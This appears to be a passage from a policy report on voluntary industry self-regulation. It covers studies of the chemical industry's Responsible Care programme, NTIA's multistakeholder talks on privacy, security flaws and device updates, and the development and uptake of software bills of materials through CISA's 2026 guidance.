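The best evidence from outside computing concerns Responsible Care, a programme started in 1989 by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's main American trade body. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

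The codes required effort but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it could choose by how much and might technically comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the end of the 1990s the association had not yet expelled anyone for falling short.

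Responsible Care was an industry programme with no government convener, and its members had formally promised to follow it, which on paper is a stronger commitment than anyone makes to a government guide. But companies also joined the industry association for its lobbying, and some may have accepted the codes as a condition of membership.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox took each plant's reported emissions from a public register run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and line of business.

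Members were larger and better known than other firms, which fits the reputation motive. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved on this relative measure by 0.045 points a year less than non-members, a gap of about a ninth of the typical spread in firms' yearly improvement. The gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because that method relies on firms that joined or left, and few did.

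Another of their comparisons held up better. From 1990 onwards, non-members cut their total toxic emissions 11 or 12 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only 1 or 2 points faster. Plant-level figures are more favourable to the programme, with members' plants cutting emissions 6 to 11 points faster and other plants 13 to 19. In both sets of figures, the gap remained significant after allowing for fixed differences.

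King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so most firms were getting cleaner, but at different speeds.

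Joining was voluntary, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. If firms that found it hard to cut pollution were the keenest to join, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, partly by using the circumstances of each firm's other plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons that have little to do with conditions in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. That is about four years of progress at the average plant's rate of 4% a year.

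The 16% estimate of the harm is uncertain. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat different sample and specification and found no clear average effect on pollution per employee across 2,735 plants. Plausible values ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The absence of a benefit looks much more certain, because neither version found that members cleaned up faster on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

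Self-regulation may do more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and later researchers class their work with the studies in which self-regulation helped. This would fit the example of the control that costs 5. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company keeps a larger share of the benefit from preventing one than from making the air downwind cleaner.

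### Outside inspectors, and other voluntary programmes

The chemical association eventually tightened its programme. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), an industry spokesman said the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every participant had to obtain independent certification. According to a federal report that King cites in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

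The inspectors' effect is hard to isolate. The association made inspections compulsory for every member at once, so researchers can only compare members with outsiders before and after the change, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* does for accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. But the association had also rewritten its codes a few years earlier, which may explain part of any difference, and serious accidents are rare enough for chance to play a large part. Outside certification is a plausible remedy for the original programme's obvious defect, that companies marked their own work, but it is less well tested than its popularity suggests.

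Studies of other voluntary environmental programmes are also inconclusive. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list two studies that found such programmes effective, three that found them ineffective and two that found them harmful. Both studies that found harm are about Responsible Care, and two of the three that found programmes ineffective are earlier work by Vidovic and Khanna. The list is a short tally in the paper's introduction, without the stated search method or common scale of a systematic review. A common scale matters because the programmes differ so much. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) point out that some come with a reward or threat from a regulator, such as a Mexican scheme in which certified firms could delay inspections and possible fines, while others begin as an industry's effort to repair its image.

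The American nuclear industry shows how the threat of regulatory action can strengthen self-regulation. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also began as self-regulation, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Few companies were involved, they faced little competition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. AI supply chains have many more participants and no such regulator.

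### What to expect from the technology cases

If this account is right, shared formats should spread further than costly controls, even when both appear in the same document. Companies are also likely to adopt the visible parts of a format before the parts that take more work.

Participants will probably weaken the text on costly controls until the most reluctant company they need will accept it, even if no company has a formal veto. Four of the five firms can launch a common format without the fifth, so they can proceed over its objections. But they have to take objections seriously when they come from a hosting company that all five depend on, because its carelessness would undo much of their own effort.

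Adoption of costly controls should rise when a large buyer demands them or a legislature credibly threatens to require them, and fall back if the demand or threat goes away. It would count against this explanation if a costly control spread widely without either, or if a cheap common format failed to spread after several large firms had adopted it.

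## What did the Commerce Department's talks on privacy, security flaws and device updates produce?

Besides its talks on software components, NTIA convened five sets of talks between 2012 and 2017, three on privacy and two on security. Each produced at least one published document, but the documents differ in who supported them and how much work they involved for companies. Nobody was required to check whether companies used them.

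| Talks | Dates | What the participants published |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile app transparency | July 2012 to July 2013 | A code for short privacy notices |
| Facial recognition | February 2014 to June 2016 | Privacy recommendations for commercial use |
| Drones | August 2015 to May 2016 | Best practices on privacy, transparency and accountability |
| Reporting security flaws | September 2015 to December 2016 | A survey, a policy template and advice on flaws that affect several suppliers |
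| Updates for connected devices | October 2016 to late 2017 | Advice on informing buyers and on securing the update process |

### A privacy label for apps

In February 2012 the White House proposed that Congress enact a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, and directed NTIA to convene talks on how its principles would apply to particular kinds of business. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the participants were to write "legally enforceable codes of conduct". No company had to adopt a code, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised to follow one and then didn't. In return, the administration wanted the FTC to be able to exempt companies that followed an approved code from enforcement of the new rights. Congress never passed the bill of rights, so companies that signed a code took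 on the legal risk without getting the exemption.

NTIA chose mobile apps as the first subject, and the participants narrowed the work to a short notice telling users what data an app collects and who receives it. NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013) lists eight categories of data, including location, contacts, browser history and health information, and eight categories of recipient, such as advertising networks, data resellers and government bodies. Under the code, data counts as collected only if it leaves the phone.

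Suppose a torch app sends the phone's location to an advertising network, which uses it to choose adverts. The developer has to list both location and advertising networks in the notice. If the developer also sends the location to an analytics firm, the notice can omit the firm as long as a contract limits it to serving the app and forbids it to pass the data on. The developer can also leave out data needed to improve the app or to limit how often someone sees the same advert. If the app contains someone else's advertising code, which copies the user's contacts without the developer's knowledge, the developer doesn't have to disclose this until he or she learns of it, unless he or she deliberately avoided finding out. This exemption is generous, because developers assemble apps largely from other people's components, and a developer who never thinks to check them can honestly leave out the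 data they collect.

The code encourages developers to show the notice before installation, when a user could still pick a different app, but doesn't require it. Developers must normally list all sixteen categories, though they may put those that don't apply in smaller type. A company that endorses the code may list only the relevant categories if its own good-faith tests show that users find this clearly easier to use or understand. The participants seem to have disagreed about which categories to list and left the question to user tests.

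John Verdi, who led the talks for NTIA, counted 142 earlier versions of this six-page document, of which 19 became public, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is more than two versions a week for a year. Verdi also said that the code was not a government product, but *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) describes the text as written by the organiser. They could both be right if NTIA's staff kept the master copy and the participants decided what went into it, but the disagreement shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who wrote the text.

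On 25 July 2013 the participants agreed to stop drafting the code and start reviewing, testing and implementing it, which was a weaker commitment than agreeing to adopt it. NTIA's head, Lawrence Strickling, called the agreement a "seminal milestone". WSGR Data Advisor's *Digital Advertising Alliance Releases Guidance on the Application of Its Self-Regulatory Principles* (2013) describes the text as temporarily "frozen" for testing. Jeff Chester, who ran the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, complained that the meeting had gone from no consensus to a consensus that the document was final for now. He later sent the White House a 34-page report in which, according to Adweek, he accused the talks of "failing on all counts". He released the report on the day NTIA met participants to discuss the lessons of the first year.

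Fourteen organisations put statements on NTIA's page. Most were trade associations and advocacy groups, and only two were companies: Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and Lookout, which makes security software for phones. Carson's *Can a Facial Recognition Code of Conduct Be Built* credits the same two companies with taking action. Intuit developed open-source code for the notice, and Lookout released a version that other developers could customise.

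Other companies had reasons not to adopt the code. Wiley Rein's *NTIA Mobile Apps Privacy Process Moves Forward* (2013), a note by a law firm that took part in the talks, warned that the FTC could enforce a public pledge to follow it. The code contains a similar warning. Developers also had other sources of advice, since the FTC, California's attorney general and the advertising industry all published guidance for mobile apps that year. The participants could have reconvened if tests showed that consumers didn't understand the notices, but NTIA scheduled no further meetings.

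Few developers seem to have wanted the notice, even though shared formats often spread easily. The reason may be that developers don't benefit from each other's use of it, since a torch app gains nothing when a rival posts a privacy notice too. Users benefit, while the developer pays to check what the app does and may lose customers by telling them. Short labels eventually became common because app stores required them. Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label when they submit a new app or an update, and Google imposed a similar rule in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves, so the labels can be wrong, but developers who leave them out lose access to the store.

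### The walkout over faces

NTIA opened its talks on facial recognition in February 2014. By the end of April the participants had met four times and written nothing. Carson reports that at the April meeting they were still working through hypothetical cases, such as a shop photographing customers to track them, or someone using the technology on people at a controversial rally. Chester wanted companies to bring in people who could explain how their products used the technology, but industry representatives replied that companies wouldn't discuss products before launch. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America said that the app talks had at least included app makers, whereas the companies that used facial recognition seemed to be missing. Representatives of four trade associations replied, one after another, that they were in the room and waiting for a draft.

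Grant had a point all the same. A trade association can negotiate for its members, but it can't adopt anything for them.

The talks broke down over consent. According to Hunton (2015), the dispute was over whether a company may use facial recognition on people unless they object, or only once they have agreed. In a joint statement quoted by The Intercept, the advocates said they couldn't get agreement even on the most extreme case, in which a company that people have never heard of tracks them as they walk down a public street and identifies them by name.

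Both sides had clear reasons for refusing to move. A right to opt out is of very little use to people on the street, who can't object to a company they don't know is there. But a camera has to scan a face before it can tell whether that person has agreed to be scanned, so a strict opt-in rule would have ruled out some of the products that companies hoped to sell, and the advocates thought those products shouldn't exist.

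In June 2015, after 16 months and about a dozen meetings, nine groups left the talks, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement of Privacy Advocates Withdrawing from NTIA Negotiations* (2015), they were all the privacy advocates who had taken part from the start. NTIA said it would continue the talks.

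Participants at the next meeting, in July, considered two competing drafts, one of them from NetChoice, an association of online businesses. Its policy counsel, Carl Szabo, called the meeting productive and said that companies should give people meaningful control before sharing their facial data with others who wouldn't otherwise have it. He also invited the advocates back. Biometric Update's *Netchoice calls NTIA facial recognition meeting “extremely productive”* reports that the association mainly worried that strict rules would cover everyday uses, such as tagging friends and relatives in a personal photo album.

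This is a reasonable concern but a poor answer to the advocates' example, because the participants could have required consent for identifying strangers in the street without requiring it for photo albums. Albums were also not as harmless as NetChoice implied. Illinois law already required consent to use people's biometric data, and Facebook users there sued over the company's photo-tagging feature in 2015. Facebook paid $650 million to settle.

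The remaining participants finished their text in June 2016. According to Biometric Update's *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct*, it recommends that companies disclose how they collect, store and share facial data, post notices where they use the technology on their premises, protect the data and give people a way to contact them. It also makes the weaker recommendation that companies "consider" privacy when they design their data programmes. The text doesn't cover security applications or any use by government. CDT objected that it didn't even recommend asking permission before tracking people in public or using their faces in decisions about jobs, credit or housing.

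After the opponents left, the remaining participants were able to agree on a document within a year, but almost no one supported it except the people whose conduct it was meant to change. In the statements that Biometric Update quotes, four trade associations praised the document, but none named a company that would follow it.

### Drones

The drone talks went better. A presidential memorandum of 15 February 2015 ordered them, so their mandate was separate from the White House privacy plan (NTIA, 2016). Some objections were familiar. Chester's group told NTIA to leave the subject to the FTC because it believed the Commerce Department had a conflict of interest, as it existed mainly to promote American business (Next TV's *CDD Tells NTIA to Bow Out of Drone Privacy* reported the filing). ITIF (2015), a technology think tank, pointed out a problem that also applies to AI: when a young industry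 is convened, many of the companies that will matter later don't exist yet or are too small to attend.

Participants in the drone privacy talks agreed on a document at their meeting on 18 May 2016 and closed the process, according to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*. Dozens of organisations had taken part over 13 months. *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process* (2016) calls the outcome a consensus but acknowledges that some participants declined to support it. CDT, which had walked out of the facial-recognition talks eleven months earlier, was among the supporters. A drone operator can usually tell people about a flight, limit what the camera keeps and still do the job, so the two sides had more room to compromise than in the facial-recognition talks. As with the other privacy texts, nobody had to report whether operators followed the document.

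### Security flaws and updates

In the summer of 2015, *Remarks of Lawrence Strickling Regarding Multistakeholder Process at Internet Governance Forum USA* announced talks on the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. Outside researchers find many of these flaws. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately so that the supplier can fix it before criminals learn of it. But if the supplier ignores the report or threatens to sue, the researcher has a reason to publish the flaw or keep quiet about it.

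The talks on security flaws began in Berkeley, California, in September 2015, and brought together researchers, software companies, and makers of cars and medical devices. The participants split into groups with separate tasks instead of negotiating one text. One group surveyed researchers and companies and published the results in December 2016. Of the 414 researchers who answered, 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Only 15% expected payment for a report, while 70% expected the company to keep them informed. But 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company.

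Respondents volunteered for the survey, and researchers who care about disclosure were probably the most likely to answer, so 92% is surely too high for researchers in general. This selection makes the figure for legal threats more telling, because most respondents saw a legal risk in reporting flaws even though they were well disposed to doing so.

The 285 companies and other organisations that answered fell roughly into those with established procedures for handling flaws and those without. Of those with procedures, 76% had developed them mainly by looking at their own practice, and fewer had turned to competitors or international standards. Only about one in three respondents considered whether their suppliers had such procedures, or required them to. This matters for supply chains because a company with an excellent reporting programme can still fail to learn about a flaw in a component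 it bought.

Another group wrote a template for companies that had never had a disclosure policy, particularly in industries where a flaw could injure someone. A company fills in which products the policy covers, how to send a report and what will happen next. It also promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A company that wants the reports gives up very little by making that promise, which addresses the fear of legal action found in the survey.

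A third group worked with FIRST, an international association of security response teams, on flaws that affect several suppliers at once. If ten companies use the same faulty library and one publishes its fix early, attackers learn how to break into the other nine. FIRST published the group's guidelines under its own name and revised them in 2020, whereas no organization owned the app code after its participants dispersed.

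Companies did not rush to adopt the advice. In 2018, two years after a free template for disclosure policies appeared, the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, looked at 331 makers of connected consumer products and found that fewer than one in ten had a public policy for receiving reports of security flaws. The template was aimed at more than consumer products, though, and a company might handle reports without publishing a policy. Governments later made disclosure policies compulsory for some devices.

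NTIA's talks on updates for connected devices opened in Austin, Texas, on 19 October 2016. Two days later, attackers used a network of hijacked devices, many of them cameras and video recorders, to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Users across much of the United States lost access to sites such as Twitter and Netflix. Many of the hijacked devices had built-in passwords that their owners couldn't easily change.

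The talks' best-known document, finished in 2017, recommends that manufacturers tell buyers whether a device can receive security updates, how it receives them and when the manufacturer expects to stop providing them. Other groups wrote about securing the update process, existing standards and the incentives to provide updates. The participants did not recommend how long a manufacturer should support a device. In comments on a draft, the FTC wanted companies to give buyers a guaranteed minimum support period instead of an expected end date.

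The omission fits the difference between formats and costly controls. Printing a date on a box is cheap, but paying engineers to keep updating a five-year-old doorbell is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to website owners who never bought the doorbell but whose sites stay online. If enough manufacturers publish the date, buyers can use it to choose between products, which gives manufacturers some reason to compete on it.

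### Was it the method or the missing law?

Tene and Hughes make the fullest academic case for blaming the method, but their case study is of talks run by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, rather than by NTIA. From 2011, the W3C tried to agree on "Do Not Track", a browser setting that would let users tell websites not to follow them around the internet. By March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences and eight face-to-face meetings, most lasting several days, and still hadn't agreed on what "tracking" meant.

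Tene and Hughes interviewed participants and found a long list of procedural faults. Nobody knew exactly what counted as consensus, and the chairs changed how they measured it. They had little power to close an issue, so people kept reopening old ones. Large companies paid fees of more than $68,000 to take part, and smaller organisations paid thousands, which made it costly for small firms to join and possible for large interests to fill the room. The article ends with six conditions for doing better:

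- achievable goals;
- clear rules for voting and consensus;
- fair representation;
- an early draft to argue over;
- a chair or editor who can put decisions in writing;
- ideally, the prospect of formal rules if the talks fail.

Critics had warned NTIA about some of this before its first meeting. ACLU (2012) wanted participants to agree on procedure first and then choose their own topics, and said NTIA had the order backwards by announcing topics itself. TechFreedom, a think tank with very different politics, warned of "failure by design" and asked how participants would vote and who would approve the codes. After the app talks, Grant, quoted by the privacy consultant Gellman, blamed the flaws in the code on flaws in the process.

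But NTIA avoided several of W3C's faults. It charged no fee, let people join remotely and had no official mailing list where arguments could continue between meetings. Tene and Hughes themselves say that the app talks "fared somewhat better", though they were slow and the result was modest. Better procedure could not have settled the dispute over facial recognition. The companies could have ignored a vote for opt-in, and a vote for opt-out would presumably have driven away the advocates, who left anyway.

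Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, blames the lack of federal privacy law and enforcement, though her joint submission to the drone talks, *Comments of Assistant Professor Margot E. Kaminski, Amie Stepanovich, & Nabiha Syed*, had praised NTIA for providing an open forum. The title of her article refers to a "penalty default", an idea from contract law. Lawmakers choose a fallback rule that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it must reveal what it knows to bargain for something else. In regulation, this means a strict rule takes effect unless companies help to write a better one.

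If a strict law applies whenever talks fail, a firm can save money by agreeing to a less expensive voluntary code. If nothing happens when talks fail, agreeing only adds expense, and more so because the FTC can enforce the firm's public promise. Kaminski suggests that companies may therefore see NTIA's talks themselves as the penalty, and have less reason to take part seriously or adopt the results. The problem is worst for new technologies, which NTIA tended to choose as subjects, because the fewest laws cover them.

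The history of Do Not Track partly supports her argument. According to Tene and Hughes, browser makers engaged seriously with the idea only after FTC staff backed it in a December 2010 report, which raised the possibility of legislation. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the W3C group, told Tene and Hughes that each side hinted at concessions when events outside the talks threatened it. Those threats came from browser companies as well as officials. A company that controls a browser or an app store can, like a law, make participants worse off if talks fail.

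The legal explanation is harder to apply to facial recognition. The talks broke down over consent even though Illinois and Texas already required companies to get it before using the technology to identify people. The Intercept cites an estimate that these laws covered one American in eight. But they were a poor substitute for a penalty default, because following NTIA's code would not have excused a company from obeying them. Companies had to get consent in Illinois but not in Ohio, whether or not they adopted a code. To get companies to agree to a code, a law has to offer them something in return, as the abandoned safe harbour was meant to do.

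The security talks are a better test, because NTIA used much the same method and no general federal law required companies to have a disclosure policy or provide updates. The talks still produced documents that both researchers and companies could support. The participants' interests conflicted less than in the privacy talks. A software company usually wants to know about a flaw, and a researcher usually wants it fixed. They argue about deadlines, credit and lawsuits, but both can achieve their main aims. In the facial-recognition talks, advocates wanted to stop some of what companies wanted to do.

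Opposed interests explain the breakdown better than the missing law, which doesn't by itself explain why one set of talks failed and another succeeded. The side that preferred no agreement could wait because it faced no serious consequences if the talks failed. Procedure slowed the privacy talks and probably made the texts vaguer. The comparison is rough, with only five cases, and the participants in the security talks chose easier tasks. Writing a template for volunteers is less contentious than deciding what every company may do.

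Even where interests overlapped, companies had little reason to adopt the expensive parts. The device talks produced no minimum support period, and most consumer device makers had no disclosure policy in 2018. Kaminski's argument seems stronger about whether companies will adopt a text than about whether people can agree on one.

Later events in privacy fit her account too. California passed a broad privacy law in June 2018, and other states were considering their own. When NTIA asked for views on federal privacy policy later that year, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Advertising Federation were among the industry groups that urged Congress to pass a law, according to the National Law Review. They wanted it to override state laws.

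## What did the talks on software ingredient lists produce, and are the lists used?

In 2018, after its talks on connected devices, NTIA began talks on the components inside ordinary software. Of all its talks, these are the most similar to what the two Senate bills would order, because software, like an AI model, passes through many suppliers who often have no contract with the final buyer. The participants wanted every program to come with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of its components. Governments in more than a dozen countries now recommend such lists, but there is much less evidence that the lists are accurate or that buyers use them.

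### How a list answers "are we affected?"

Suppose a hospital buys a program called Ward Scheduler, and the supplier sends this SBOM with it:

| Component | Version | Made by | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward Scheduler | 4.2 | Northside Software | (the product itself) |
| PageBuilder | 5.3 | PageBuilder project | Ward Scheduler |
| ReportMaker | 2.8 | ReportMaker Ltd | Ward Scheduler |
| Log4j | 2.14.1 | Apache Software Foundation | ReportMaker |
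| DataLink | 1.6 | DataLink project | Ward Scheduler |

Log4j is a real library that Java programs use to record what they do. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a computer by getting a program to log a specially written line of text. The hospital searches its SBOMs for Log4j and finds version 2.14.1, which has the flaw, on the fourth line. The last column shows that Log4j is inside ReportMaker, which is inside Ward Scheduler. The hospital can disconnect the scheduler that afternoon and ask the supplier for an update.

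Without the list, probably no one at the hospital would think to check a scheduling program. The supplier might not know about the problem either, because it chose ReportMaker but not Log4j.

But an incomplete list can mislead the hospital. If the version is missing, the hospital knows only that it may have a problem. If the Log4j line is missing, the hospital will conclude that it is safe and stop looking, which is worse than having no list. Even a correct line can raise a false alarm, because ReportMaker may contain Log4j without running the faulty part.

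Real SBOMs are also too long to check by eye. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,143 components in popular JavaScript projects, most of them components of other components.

### Thirteen meetings

NTIA held the first meeting on 19 July 2018. *Software Component Transparency*, NTIA's web page for the talks, lists security managers from Oracle, the medical equipment maker Siemens Healthineers and the New York Presbyterian hospital network among the opening speakers. The privacy talks had set companies against advocates for the public, but in these talks some of the people asking for information were large customers of the companies that had it.

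Software suppliers had long been wary of such lists. They usually objected that attackers could use a list to pick targets, that competitors could learn how a company built its products, and that customers would demand urgent fixes for flaws that no one could exploit in practice. Supporters replied that attackers can already take a product apart to look for old components, and that naming a component doesn't reveal the supplier's own code.

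Participants also took these worries into account. Suppliers didn't have to publish an SBOM and could share it only with authorized customers. To deal with false alarms, participants worked on a separate notice, called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), in which a supplier can state that a flaw in a component doesn't affect its product.

The participants split into four groups. One defined the problem and the terms, one collected examples of how people used component lists, one studied existing formats, and one ran a trial in healthcare. All the groups met together thirteen times between July 2018 and April 2021, in person or online, and did most of their work between meetings. Under the late 2019 schedule, someone who joined every group would have spent three and a half hours a week on calls, not counting reading or drafting.

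At the fourth meeting, in April 2019, a senior NTIA official described transparency as "a lighter-weight tool than regulation" and told participants that the process belonged to them, according to NTIA's transcript. The official running the meeting added that people had warned NTIA against publishing a paper and then considering the job done. NTIA took the warning seriously, and a group on awareness and adoption later began looking for industries that might use SBOMs, which no one had done for the app privacy code.

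The hardest technical question that day was how to name components. The same component can have several names, and two companies can give different components the same name. NTIA's raw notes record proposals for lists of aliases, long random numbers, a scheme like internet domain names, and letting each supplier name its own products. One participant dismissed the naming scheme behind the main US database of software flaws as "what not to do", partly because a product often got a name only after someone found a flaw in it. Others wanted to keep that scheme because people already used it. The participants asked the group on definitions to describe the problem more clearly, but it has never been fully solved.

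They also disagreed about how an SBOM should reach a customer. A speaker for the hospitals feared there would be "300 different ways" to find the lists. Some wanted a central store, at least for medical devices, while others preferred each supplier to run its own.

### The healthcare trial and the choice of formats

In a joint trial, medical-device makers produced SBOMs for some of their devices and hospitals tried to use them, partly by rehearsing their response to an incident. The group insisted that it was looking for surprises and that the trial shouldn't define the minimum that every SBOM must contain. According to the April notes, participants knew that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, might use the results. This gave device makers a reason to take part that most software companies lacked. The FDA later gained the power to require SBOMs for new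 devices.

By September 2019 the groups had nearly finished four documents. *Moving Toward a More Transparent Software Supply Chain* (Friedman, 2019) describes them: a definition of an SBOM and its basic contents, an account of the benefits to people who make, choose and run software, a survey of formats, and a report on the healthcare trial. Allan Friedman, who ran the talks for NTIA, wrote that the trial had shown SBOMs to be possible in one industry. That claim is fair but limited. The companies and hospitals had volunteered, so the trial couldn't show whether reluctant suppliers would produce good lists. It also couldn't show whether having the lists would make hospitals safer.

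The participants published the documents that autumn and continued their work. A second trial was to include more hospitals, as well as technology and security companies. Friedman wrote in *Stakeholders Prepare for Further Work on Software Transparency in 2020* that the groups would also catalogue the available tools and look for gaps.

The participants' most consequential choice was to work with all three existing formats rather than pick one or invent another. SPDX came from the open-source world, where companies first needed it to keep track of licences. CycloneDX came from security specialists, and SWID tags came from people who manage companies' software inventories. The participants matched each item in their definition to the corresponding field in each format, and planned a tool to translate between the formats.

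This made agreement easier. A company that already used SPDX didn't have to change anything, and supporters of the other formats had no reason to walk out. The number of formats later fell without a vote because hardly anyone used SWID tags for SBOMs. SPDX and CycloneDX are still close rivals, and both have become formal standards, SPDX through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and CycloneDX through Ecma, another standards body. The participants' voluntary advice therefore relies on voluntary consensus standards for its technical detail.

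The drawback of accepting existing formats is that two files can both be valid SPDX and still describe the same program quite differently. The participants agreed on which fields to include but only loosely specified what to put in them.

### The government's own list

President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery that hackers had got into US agencies through an update to SolarWinds network software. The order told the Commerce Department and NTIA to publish the "minimum elements" of an SBOM. NTIA proposed a list on 2 June, allowed fifteen days for comments, and published the final version on 12 July.

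NTIA could move that fast because the participants had already done most of the thinking. Its June proposal, *Software Bill of Materials Elements and Considerations* (2021), took its data fields from the participants' 2019 definition. Until then the participants had written the documents and NTIA had only helped, but now NTIA decided what to keep. It dropped one field from the June proposal, a cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint for a file, and added a timestamp.

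The final list had seven data fields:

- the name of the supplier;
- the name of the component;
- its version;
- other unique identifiers, such as a package URL, which combines a package's source, name and usually its version in one line;
- the dependency relationship, meaning which component is part of which;
- the author of the SBOM;
- the time when the author compiled it.

The other two parts concerned automation and working practices. An SBOM had to be in SPDX, CycloneDX or SWID format so that computers could read it. The practices covered how often to update the list, how many layers of components to include, how to mark missing information, how to deliver the list, who could see it, and how to treat honest mistakes. NTIA asked only for the top layer of components, with enough detail to trace the rest.

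The list didn't require anyone to produce an SBOM, although federal purchasing rules, the medical-device law and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act later pressured some suppliers to do so. The talks formally ended in April 2022, when NTIA (2022) announced that participants had released their last documents in 2021.

The clearest success of the talks is a shared vocabulary. Before 2018, people who wanted component lists used several names for them and didn't agree on what they should contain. NTIA's *Software Bill of Materials Related Efforts* (2021) lists about thirty standards, guides and contract templates that a working group had collected by October 2021. They include model contract terms for American electricity companies, advice from the Dutch government and draft FDA guidance. The list overstates the talks' reach, because it also counts a car-security standard that doesn't mention SBOMs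 and a banking guide from 2015, three years before the talks began. Still, none of NTIA's privacy texts spread nearly as far.

### CISA takes the pen

By the time NTIA closed the talks, CISA had taken over the work. On 22 August 2025 it published a draft revision for comment, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025). CISA received more than 90 comments, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*. The final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), appeared on 29 July 2026 and replaced the 2021 list. Seventeen other agencies signed it as co-authors, and with CISA they represent fourteen countries.

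The revision raises the number of data fields from seven to seventeen. Most of the new ones describe the list itself, such as the tool that made it, the tool's version, and whether the author compiled the list before, during or after turning the source code into a finished program. The timing matters because the components a developer requests in the source code can differ from those that end up in the finished program. The author must also digitally sign the list so that recipients can detect tampering. For each component, the list must now give the licence and the hash, which NTIA left out in 2021. In the PyTorch compromise, the malicious package had the same name as the real one, so a list of names would not have exposed it, but a hash could have.

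CISA also changed some of the original elements:

| 2021 | 2026 | CISA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Component producer, meaning whoever created the component | People couldn't tell whether a distributor counted as the supplier |
| Depth: the top layer of components | Coverage: every component, at every layer | Tools can now find them |
| "Known unknowns" | Separate labels for what the author doesn't know and what the author is withholding | Organisations found the old wording ambiguous |
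| Three accepted formats | SPDX and CycloneDX named as the widely used ones | Few people or tools use SWID tags for SBOMs |

The agencies stress that the revision creates no new requirements. It can still affect suppliers through contracts. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* cites a January 2026 White House budget office memorandum that lets federal agencies write SBOM clauses into contracts but doesn't require them to.

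The revision includes no test for whether a list is complete, as the TechInformed headline implies. The agencies put checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness outside its scope, and suggest that buyers who want them could use other tools to look for missing components. They also leave out extra fields for AI systems, which are covered in separate guidance from the G7 countries.

The community that NTIA assembled had less control over the 2026 revision than over the 2019 documents. It could comment, but the agencies wrote the text, much as NIST does with its own guides. CISA continued to support open working groups for a time. One of them wrote *Improving Risk Management Decisions with SBOM Data*, which OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, published in September 2025 with a disclaimer that CISA had neither drafted nor endorsed it. In the 2026 revision, the agencies promise to keep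 bringing experts together, but they don't announce any meetings or give the community a formal role in the next version.

### Lists produced

The number of software ingredient lists (SBOMs) that exist depends on what counts as producing one. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, will generate an SBOM on request for any project whose owner hasn't turned off the underlying feature. If those count, millions of projects have one, although most of their developers have never thought about it.

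Deliberate publication is much rarer. In *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) searched the source code and latest releases of 26,823 projects for SBOMs that developers had made for security, licensing or managing components. They excluded files that existed only to test SBOM tools. The sample consisted of the most popular projects in each major programming language, plus a few found through a code-search engine. They found suitable SBOMs in 152 projects, or 0.56%.

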